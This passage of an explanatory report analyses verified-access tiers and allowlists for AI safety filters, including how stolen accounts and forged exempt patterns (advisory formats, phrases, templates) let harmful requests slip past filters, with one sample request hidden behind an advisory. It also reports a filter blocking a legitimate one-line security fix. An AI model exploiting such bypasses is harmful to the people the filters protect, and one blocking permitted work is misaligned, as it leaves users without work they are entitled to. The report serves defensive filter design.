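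The companies check similar things about users but loosen different safeguards. Anthropic adjusts the filters around its models. OpenAI's Daybreak program offers vetted teams either GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters off or GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. The earlier figures for Sol suggest that a looser filter would barely help verified users whose requests the model itself refuses.

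In August, Anthropic also began offering its strongest model's results to people it hasn't vetted individually. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model. Claude Security, a product for customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, therefore uses Mythos to scan their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers never prompt Mythos, so nobody has to judge the intent behind a prompt.

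### How stolen accounts erode the gain

The security team from the earlier worked example shows how far verification can move a threshold. The team's benign requests score 1 on average and harmful requests score 3. One request in 10,000 is harmful, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive. With these means, the formula for the best threshold becomes

s = 2 + ln(B) / 2,

where B is again the ratio of the weight of benign traffic to that of harmful traffic. B is about 10, so the best threshold is 3.15. The filter blocks 1.6% of benign requests and catches 44% of harmful ones.

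If verification cuts the base rate tenfold, B rises to about 100 and the best threshold for these users rises to 4.30, which is close to having no filter. Out of a million requests, the filter then blocks about 480 benign ones, compared with 15,700 at the old threshold. It also catches only one of the ten harmful requests, instead of about four. The change spares about 4,400 benign requests for each additional harmful request missed, more than the 1,000 the cost rule requires.

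Now suppose thieves or dishonest employees control a small share of the verified accounts. These accounts send as many requests as any other, and one in ten of those requests is harmful. The new base rate is roughly

0.00001 + (share of accounts misused × 0.1).

| Verified accounts misused | Harmful requests per million | Best threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.30 | 0.05% | 10% |
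| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 3.96 | 0.16% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 110 | 3.10 | 1.8% | 46% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,010 | 1.99 | 16% | 84% |

If about one account in 1,100 is misused, the whole benefit is lost. If one in 100 is misused, verified users should face a much stricter filter than the unverified team did. An operator who doesn't know that accounts have been stolen would leave the threshold at 4.30. With one account in 1,000 misused, about 99 harmful requests per million would then get through instead of nine.

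These results depend on invented numbers, especially the one-in-ten figure. But verified accounts are unlikely to be misused as rarely as ordinary ones, because a verified account is worth more to a thief.

Several of Anthropic's requirements make sense as ways to reduce the share of accounts misused by thieves, which depends on how often thieves get in and how long they stay. A stolen API key works for three and a half days on average if keys expire weekly, but might work for 90 days before anyone notices if nobody replaces it. Weekly replacement would therefore cut the share of accounts misused through stolen keys to about a twenty-sixth. A thief who controls the employee's laptop can take the next key too, which is a reason to add rules about devices. In Anthropic's developer console, the two higher tiers work only when API keys are switched off.

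The limits on the number of users help in a similar way. If each user has a one in 1,000 chance of losing control of an account in a year, an organisation with 1,000 approved users has a 63% chance of at least one loss. With 75 users the chance is about 7%, and with 25 it's about 2.5%.

However, organisations attest to their own security controls, and a false or outdated attestation would leave the share higher than Anthropic expects. The controls also do little to stop an approved employee from deliberately misusing the model. Anthropic's protections against such misuse are background checks, monitoring and the power to withdraw access. The employee also risks their reputation and career, whereas someone who opened an ordinary account under a false name risks only losing the account.

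Anthropic used a simpler version of this approach before the present program. In a general account of its safeguards, it describes manually reviewing some users' organisational legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security, then exempting them from its classifiers. It also pays outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials.

### Delay, documents and privacy

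./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) covers most of the complaints about verification. In it, an engineer describes being blocked in November after asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they work on. Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objects to waiting days for an approval that might not come, handing over an ID document that might leak, and losing any exemption from data retention.

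Anthropic has shortened its target response time. In October it aimed to answer within seven business days, and its current target for Defense is two days. Targets don't show how long applicants wait, but AppSec Santa describes a block in the morning and an approval in the afternoon under the old program. Applicants for a higher tier also get any lower tier they qualify for while Anthropic reviews the rest of their application.

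Approved users may still have to wait, because on several products an administrator has to switch on access for the right people. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. A security team can avoid these delays by applying before it needs access. This helps a company with no security team much less, because it may learn that it needs access only during a break-in.

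The ID requirement makes it harder to open many accounts. Tom's Guide reports that one researcher in Anthropic's biology cases used an automatically generated account and reached Claude from an unsupported region through US-based servers. Requiring a photo ID and a live selfie would make that more difficult, though not impossible for a well-funded group. It also creates a new risk for honest applicants, who have to trust one more company with a copy of their passport.

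Data retention is harder for Anthropic to give up, because the filter for a verified user may let most misuse through. In the example above, it missed nine out of ten harmful requests. Anthropic then has to rely on monitoring to catch that misuse, and monitoring requires records. Mythos models have a default data retention period of 30 days, and Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags unless a customer has an exemption.

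The engineer is partly wrong about exemptions. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it in the program for internal work. Others have fewer choices. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, which describes the earlier program, suggests that API customers who don't want their data kept set up a separate workspace, with retention on, for security work only. Anthropic is also building a system that automatically monitors records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. That would answer much of the objection for large companies, but probably not for an independent researcher.

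The engineer's last complaint is that criminals don't apply for anything, because they can use open models without safeguards. The engineer then used one, GLM 5.3, to confirm the flaw and fix it. For work that open models do well, verification mostly inconveniences honest people, though it can still slow down attackers who need something those models can't do. Vidoc Security's *The Fable of the Banished Model* distinguishes finding bugs, much of which public models can now do, from building a reliable chain of exploits, which is much harder. By that reasoning, the case for verification is stronger for the Red Team tier than for Defense.

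### Who gets left out

Individuals can get only Defense access, so an independent researcher can analyse malware but can't get the filter loosened for exploit development, however good their record. A freelance penetration tester might get Red Team access by registering a business, since a firm can apply if it has a recent vulnerability credit in its own name. A small firm without such a credit or a formal accreditation needs at least two certified testers, which rules out anyone who works alone.

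Access can also depend on nationality and location. According to Fortune (2026), the US export controls of June treated giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any non-citizen as an export, even inside the United States. A foreign government can therefore close a verified account that a European company relies on. Vidoc Security points out that Chinese developers face no such restriction and will probably build comparable models. The European Commission said at the time that it was assessing the implications for EU citizens.

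An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that, when deciding whether to turn an organisation away, the company considers the legal environment in which the organisation operates and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access. It also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic has since dropped this list from the page, but may still apply the criteria. They fit the calculation above, because a verified account can also end up in the wrong hands if a government can order the company to hand it over. But a hospital's security team in a country where the government has this power loses access through no fault of its own.

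Developers who fix security flaws but aren't security professionals are the hardest group to serve this way. Defense is for security teams, other employees who regularly do security work, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and researchers. A developer who patches their own product twice a year doesn't clearly fit any of these groups.

Anthropic says such developers don't need verification because its ordinary models can review code and patch known issues. If so, the filter blocked the one-line fix by mistake, and improving the default filter would be a better remedy than having developers apply for verification with a passport. Claude Security could help some of these developers, but it is only available on the Enterprise plan. They also apply its patches using whichever models they already have, so a default filter could still interrupt the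 fix.

### Blocks after approval

Anthropic warns approved users that they should still expect some model refusals and classifier blocks on work that their tier allows. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that a customer received in September under the old program, tells users to check first that they are signed in to the right organisation and that their work isn't prohibited. They can then report a suspected false positive through a form, and Anthropic's team reviews that block.

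The email also says that building command-and-control infrastructure, which attackers use to direct machines they have taken over, stays blocked. Professional red teams often simulate this. It isn't on the current list of prohibited activities, but that list isn't exhaustive, so a red team would do well to ask before assuming it is allowed.

None of the three sources (that email, the program's help page and the August announcement) gives a false-positive rate for verified users. Anthropic's announced reductions in cyber interventions and biology fallbacks apply to the default filters. OpenAI's completion rates for Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are more relevant because they cover what vetted teams can use, but they are based on a chosen set of difficult requests and don't show how often a team gets blocked in a normal week.

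Those three Anthropic documents also don't give the share of verified accounts that the company has caught misusing their access, which would be more useful than another false-positive rate. If that share is well below one in 1,000, the example suggests that Anthropic could loosen the filters for approved users much further. If it's higher, the blocks those users complain about may be justified.

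## Allowlisting common legitimate patterns

Access tiers loosen a filter for particular people, while an allowlist loosens it for particular content. The allowlist contains patterns or sources that skip some or all of the filter's checks. Suppose a security company's assistant keeps blocking vulnerability advisories, the standard notices that describe a flaw in a product and how to fix it. The operator could add a rule that lets through anything formatted like an advisory. This would stop the blocks the same day without retraining or a change to the threshold, but attackers can format their requests like advisories too.

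### What an operator can exempt

An allowlist for an AI filter can contain several kinds of entry:

- a phrase, such as "for our incident report"
- a document format, such as the layout of an advisory
- a stated purpose, such as writing a rule that detects malware
- a web domain, such as a government database of software flaws, whose pages the assistant may read unfiltered
- a tool command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, which an AI agent may use without a check

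An allowlist entry for security advisories makes the filter skip any document in that format or ignore its score, even if the document ends with a request for ransomware that exploits the flaw it describes. A developer can instead train the classifier on many harmless advisories, much as Anthropic retrained its biology filter on rules that exempt benign uses. The classifier will then tend to give advisories lower scores, but it still scores each one and can flag the ransomware request as harmful.

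A classifier that has seen the advisory format only in benign examples may learn to treat any text in that format as safe. This is the reverse of the shortcut in which a classifier treats the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack.

"Allowlist" has a stricter meaning elsewhere in security. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) advises US government agencies on lists of programs that may run on a computer, which blocks all others. A forgotten entry there stops legitimate software from working, whereas an AI filter just gives unlisted content the ordinary check. But a bad entry lets something harmful through in both systems, so much of the guide's advice on choosing entries still applies.

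### The case for exempting a common pattern

The case for exempting a pattern is that it is common in benign traffic and rare in attacks, so skipping the check lets few additional attacks through. The earlier filter screens 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, with 95% recall and about 5,000 false positives. Suppose 3,000 of those false positives are advisories, and the operator finds the advisory format in only 2% of past attacks. Exempting the format would remove those 3,000 false positives and miss about two more harmful requests (2% of the 95 currently caught is 1.9).

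That is nearly 1,600 fewer false positives for each extra miss. An operator who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false positive should accept the trade. If the scores followed bell curves like those in the earlier example, raising the threshold enough to spare 3,000 benign requests would cause about four extra misses instead of two.

Habeas licensed a mark of legitimacy to email senders. According to eWeek, the company hoped that people would set stricter spam thresholds once they knew that marked mail would still arrive. A medical journal could then send subscribers an article about Viagra, even if their filters blocked nearly all other email about the drug.

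### Why past attacks are a poor guide

The 2% describes how attackers behaved when they had no reason to use the advisory format, so it doesn't predict what they will do after the exemption, when using the format gets them past the filter.

If the filter catches attacks equally well with and without the pattern, then

new recall = old recall × (1 − share of attacks that carry the pattern).

If 2% of attacks use the exempted format, recall falls from 95% to about 93%, and the exemption causes about two extra misses per million requests. If 30% of attacks use it, recall falls to 66.5%, and the exemption causes about 28 extra misses. It then spares only about 105 benign requests per extra miss, far below the 1,000 needed to justify it. In this example, the exemption stops being worthwhile once just over 3% of attacks use the format. The operator may not notice, because recall measured on a test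 set of old attacks will stay at about 93%.

SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, used this approach in 2003. It added points for signs of spam, subtracted points for many signs of legitimate mail, and treated a message as spam at 5 points. One of its rules files, headed "compensation for common false positives", gave credit for reply headers, for subject lines with newsletter words such as "weekly", and for the footer that Hotmail added to its users' messages. The developers had checked some of these rules against real mail, and they disabled one for subject lines about orders because it matched 3.6 times as much spam as legitimate mail.

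For SpamAssassin 2.50, the developers used a program to search for the scores that best sorted a collection of existing mail. The program subtracted 5 to 6.6 points for some patterns, so one forged line could cancel as many points as it took to mark a message as spam. A contributor warned about this in March 2003 in the public bug report *Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores*. By the time the discussion ended in May, users had attached examples of spam that falsely claimed to come from a particular mail program. One administrator had seen spam with total scores below zero, mostly because of fake reply headers and message IDs.

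When the developers tested smaller credits, the results depended on which mail they used. On one developer's six-week-old collection, the change looked slightly harmful. Recall fell from 87.7% to 86.7%, and false positives rose from four to five. Another developer tried the new scores on 158 spam messages that the filter had recently missed. Thirteen of them had scored below zero with the old credits, and none did with the new ones. Any stricter filter would look better on a sample made up entirely of missed spam, but those thirteen messages could only have scored below zero by getting credit for looking legitimate.

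The developers released the smaller credits as a stopgap. For version 2.60, they kept only a few credits, all hard to forge. One developer thought such rules were nearly impossible for a filter as popular as SpamAssassin.

Habeas tried to use copyright law to stop spammers from forging its mark, a haiku in an email's hidden headers. Skoll (2004), in *Check this X-header out*, explains that SpamAssassin subtracted 8 points from an email's spam score if it contained the haiku, and that Habeas promised to sue anyone who misused it. Spammers copied it anyway. A blog post called *Spamassassin* describes a Viagra advertisement that carried the haiku and scored 0.9. Without the credit it would have scored 8.9, above the limit of 5. Skoll had seen similar abuse by March 2004 and set the credit to zero.

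The Register's *Habeas sues haiku abusers* (2003) reported Habeas's first lawsuits in April 2003. ClickZ's *Spam Fighter Habeas Wins One* reported that a court awarded the company $104,103.20 in a later case, of which it had collected $3,876 by then. Anyone can copy three lines of verse in seconds, and a lawsuit deters only people the company can find and who have money to lose.

### How cheaply an attacker can produce the pattern

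How safe an exemption is depends mostly on how hard it is for an attacker to produce the pattern. A contributor to the SpamAssassin discussion proposed sorting rules by this difficulty. Anyone can add a simple header. Spammers can also make several headers agree with each other, but that takes more work. They can't forge the record that the recipient's own mail server adds on delivery.

The table gives a rough ranking for AI filters, from cheapest to most expensive.

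| Exempt pattern | What an attacker has to do | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Type it | Seconds |
| Stated purpose | Claim it, and word the request to fit | Seconds to minutes |
| Document format | Copy a public example and fill it in | Minutes |
| Tool command | Get harmful code or instructions into something the command runs | Minutes if the agent handles strangers' files, otherwise much more |
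| Web domain | Publish on the site, break into it or take over its name | Minutes on a site open to anyone, possibly weeks on a well-run one |

The last two rows cover a wide range because the risk depends on who else can write to the source. An agent that downloads a stranger's project and runs its tests is running code the stranger wrote, even though the command is the same one the operator considered harmless on the company's own code.

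An attacker also has to find out that the pattern is exempt. SpamAssassin published its rules, but the operator of an AI filter can keep its list private. Secrecy delays attackers somewhat, though they can still find an exemption by trial and error. Ordinary users will notice exemptions too, and may share a phrase that stops the filter from interrupting them.

Some patterns are easy to imitate but fairly safe to exempt, because using them defeats the attacker's purpose. For example, an operator might exempt requests to sort a text into one of five fixed one-word categories, and have the software discard any other reply. An attacker can write such a request in seconds, but gets only one word back.

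### Whether common patterns cause most false positives

The case for an allowlist also assumes that a few patterns cause a large share of the false positives. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this for web domains in *Indicator of Benignity*, using six years of complaints to Palo Alto Networks, whose firewalls block domains that its detectors flag as malicious. The company's researchers upheld about 121,000 complaints, or 98%.

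Of the addresses that users complained about, 97.7% drew only one complaint. Combining five public lists of popular sites would have covered at most about 38% of the domains involved. About half of the domains ranked below five millionth in one popularity ranking, and an allowlist long enough to include them would also exempt many malicious domains.

Liu and colleagues therefore built IOBHunter, which uses a language model to search for web pages that connect each blocked domain to a legitimate organisation. It then checks whether trustworthy sites support the credibility of those pages, continuing until the chain of sites reaches a government website. In one example, a US regulator's site mentions a business directory, and the directory lists a food company whose domain the detectors had blocked.

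The team ran IOBHunter for two months in 2025 without letting it change any decisions. It found 4,338 false positives. A list of the million most popular domains would have caught six of them.

That comparison makes allowlists look worse than they are. The company had already applied a version of the same list, so IOBHunter was given only the remaining false positives. The 38% has the same limitation, since users complained only about domains that stayed blocked despite the existing lists. In their slides, Liu and colleagues describe IOBHunter as over 700 times more effective than the list, but they also call it a complement to allowlists, not a replacement. The evidence better supports the conclusion that adding further popular domains achieves little once an operator has exempted the obvious cases.

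False positives on AI filters may be concentrated in a few legitimate patterns. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) found that nearly all the false alarms from a guardrail for AI agents came from quotation and template reuse that users had authorised. Resetting the threshold to avoid false alarms did not work reliably on new templates. An operator with this problem has good reason to want templates exempted, although templates are among the easier things for an attacker to copy.

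An operator can use the labelled sample from recalibrating the threshold to check how many false positives come from the most common patterns. If the top three account for most of them, a short allowlist could help. If they account for only a tenth, the allowlist would add a security risk while removing few false positives.

### How a reasonable entry goes wrong

An allowlist entry can cover more than the operator intended, even if attackers can't easily copy it. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) measured this for browser allowlists, in which a website names the domains that may supply scripts to its pages. The browser refuses scripts from any other domain, which is meant to protect visitors if an attacker inserts text into a page.

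An attacker may be able to misuse something on an allowed domain. Some domains return data wrapped in a function whose name comes from the request. An attacker can put code in place of the name, and the domain sends it back as a script, which the browser runs because it comes from an allowed domain. Of the 15 domains that websites most often allowed, 14 hosted something unsafe of this general kind.

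The team examined 26,011 distinct policies and found that attackers could get around 94.72% of them. That figure includes other mistakes, such as permitting any script written directly into the page. In 75.81% of the policies, attackers could get through the allowlist of script sources itself. The site owners had listed domains they considered trustworthy but couldn't keep track of everything those domains hosted.

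Complaints can push an operator towards entries that are too broad. In the Palo Alto Networks data, weebly.com, where anyone can build a website, drew 2,125 complaints, far more than any other domain. Exempting the whole domain would have settled all of them, but it would also have let through the malicious pages that attackers host there. An AI agent's allowlist has the same flaw if it exempts every command that begins with "python", because that covers every program written in Python.

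Other entries stay on the list after they are no longer needed. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that if nobody removes old versions of a program from a list, the computer will keep running versions with known security flaws. When a trusted domain expires, someone else can register it and benefit from the old owner's reputation, which Liu and colleagues call residual trust. Similarly, the operator of an AI filter might exempt a phrase for a two-week training exercise and still have it on the list two years later.

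Attackers can also compromise a legitimate source after it has been allowlisted, so knowing who owns a flagged domain isn't enough to clear it. Besides the false positives, IOBHunter found 2,051 domains that belonged to legitimate organisations but were involved in confirmed malicious activity. They made up about a third of the blocked domains for which it correctly found a legitimate owner. The share would be far lower among legitimate domains in general, because detectors had already flagged every domain in this group.

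Attackers may have got in before the operator writes the list. Sedgewick and colleagues advise building a list from a freshly installed computer, since a scan of one already in use could record malware as approved software. An operator who collects common patterns from an AI service's past traffic could likewise record attacks as legitimate, particularly if they include every request that the filter let through.

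Harmful content can also sit next to exempt content. The Viagra advertisement contained a genuine copy of the haiku, and the credit applied to the whole message. A request to an assistant might contain a real advisory followed by "Now write a program that does this to the servers below." An operator could exempt only the advisory and have the filter score the rest, but the instruction looks fairly harmless by itself, so the filter has to read the advisory to judge it.

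### Adjusting the score instead of skipping the check

An operator can leave the filter running but lower the score of any request that contains the pattern. The reduction should depend on how much more common the pattern is in benign traffic than in attacks. Suppose advisories make up 20% of a coding assistant's benign requests and 2% of its harmful ones. The odds that an advisory is harmful are then a tenth of the odds for traffic as a whole. In the bell-curve example, this raises the best threshold for advisories from 2.27 to 3.04, which is equivalent to subtracting 0.77 from their scores.

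The filter would then block 0.12% of benign advisories instead of 1.2%, so the operator gets about nine-tenths of the benefit of a full exemption. The discount is also much safer if attackers adopt the format. If 30% of attacks were laid out as advisories, overall recall would fall from 77% to 68%, compared with 54% under a full exemption. If every attack used the format, the filter would still catch 49% of them, while a full exemption would let them all through. These figures assume that the format itself doesn't change the scores.

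A discount helps only if it is small enough that a clearly harmful request stays above the threshold. The Habeas credit was 8 points against a limit of 5, so it worked much like a full exemption. Small discounts can also add up when an attacker combines several patterns, so a SpamAssassin contributor suggested capping the total credit at 5 points.

The operator also has to keep checking the 2% figure. If attackers start using the format as often as benign users do, it no longer suggests that a request is benign, and the operator should remove the discount.

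### Tying exemptions to credentials

Xiao also showed that identical exchanges can require different decisions under different policies, so the text alone isn't enough to determine whether an exemption should apply. An operator can tie the exemption to something an attacker can't supply in the text.

Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed that websites approve scripts with one-time tokens instead of a list of trusted domains. The server creates an unguessable token for each page and attaches it to every script that belongs there. An attacker who inserts a script doesn't know the token, so the browser blocks the script. In an AI application, the software that fetches advisories from the company's own database could attach a similar label, outside the text that users can edit. Exemptions for verified users work on the same principle.

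The operator can allowlist text that never changes by its cryptographic hash, a code computed from a file's exact contents. Sedgewick and colleagues consider file names and sizes too weak to use alone, because an attacker can imitate them, and recommend combining hashes with digital signatures. If a chemical plant's assistant blocks the same safety manual every time someone opens it, the operator could exempt that exact manual. Changing a single word would change the hash, so nobody could hide a request inside the manual, but the filter would still need to check what the user asks about it. The operator would also have to add a new hash for each edition.

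Credentials prove where content came from, but not that it is harmless. In one of its first lawsuits, Habeas alleged that a sender with a valid licence for its haiku, which marked email as legitimate, had broken the licence's terms. A company's advisory database may accept submissions from outsiders. Attackers can also steal credentials, as they can verified accounts.

### Limiting what an exemption can cost

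An operator can limit exemptions to categories where a miss does little damage. In the example where 30% of attacks use the exempt format, the exemption prevents about 105 false positives for each extra miss. That is worthwhile for a profanity filter if a miss is as bad as ten false positives, but not for a weapons filter if a miss is as bad as a million. A website about the history of war could therefore exempt its articles from the violence filter but still check them with the weapons filter.

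Allowlisting content for one category while still checking it for others requires separate filters, or at least separate scores, for each category. If one score covers everything, exempting an article that describes violence also exempts any weapons instructions in it. Palo Alto Networks uses a similar approach to separate filtering, in which some detectors can still raise an alert about an allowlisted domain, for example when attackers have compromised the site.

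Expiry dates help clear out allowlist entries that are no longer needed, because someone has to justify renewing each one. An operator can set a short period for a temporary project and a longer one for a stable document format. But expiry does little against attackers who move quickly. Spammers were exploiting SpamAssassin's credits within months, so most of the damage from an entry with a one-year limit could occur before anyone reviewed it.

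Letting an entry lapse also brings back the false positives, and users may be slow to report them. Half of the complaints to Palo Alto Networks arrived more than 120 days after the company flagged the domain, so a month without complaints after removing an entry doesn't show that nobody needed it.

### Scoring exempt traffic silently

The operator can keep scoring exempt requests without acting on the scores. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend a similar audit mode before enforcing a list of approved programs, and browsers have a report-only mode for script policies. An AI filter should keep scoring these requests for as long as the exemption lasts, because attackers may adopt the exempt pattern at any time.

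Counting the exempt requests that the filter would have flagged may not reveal that attackers have adopted the exempt format. In the million-request example, the filter would have flagged about 3,002 exempt advisories, two of them attacks. If 30% of attacks adopted the format, the count would rise to about 3,028. That increase of less than 1% could easily pass for an ordinary change in traffic, even though recall would have fallen from 93% to 66.5%.

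Reviewers therefore need to read a sample of the silent flags. If they check 300 at random, they should expect to find about three attacks after the change, but would probably have found none before it. Starting with the highest scores might reveal a problem sooner. An operator with no budget for this can't really tell whether an exemption is still safe.

Like other monitoring, silent scoring can't undo a dangerous reply. It also misses any attack that the filter scores as benign. Before adding an entry, the operator can have testers put the pattern into known attacks and look for ways to exploit it.

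The operator should also keep exempt traffic out of the filter's training data unless someone has checked it. SpamAssassin could learn from the mail it received, treating messages with a low enough total score as examples of legitimate mail. When spammers began forging the haiku, the user guenther warned in *SA rules adjustment* that the filter would learn from the forgeries and start to misjudge legitimate mail as well. If an AI filter were retrained on everything its allowlist let through, including attacks, it could likewise learn to score those attacks as benign, and deleting the allowlist entry would not undo that.
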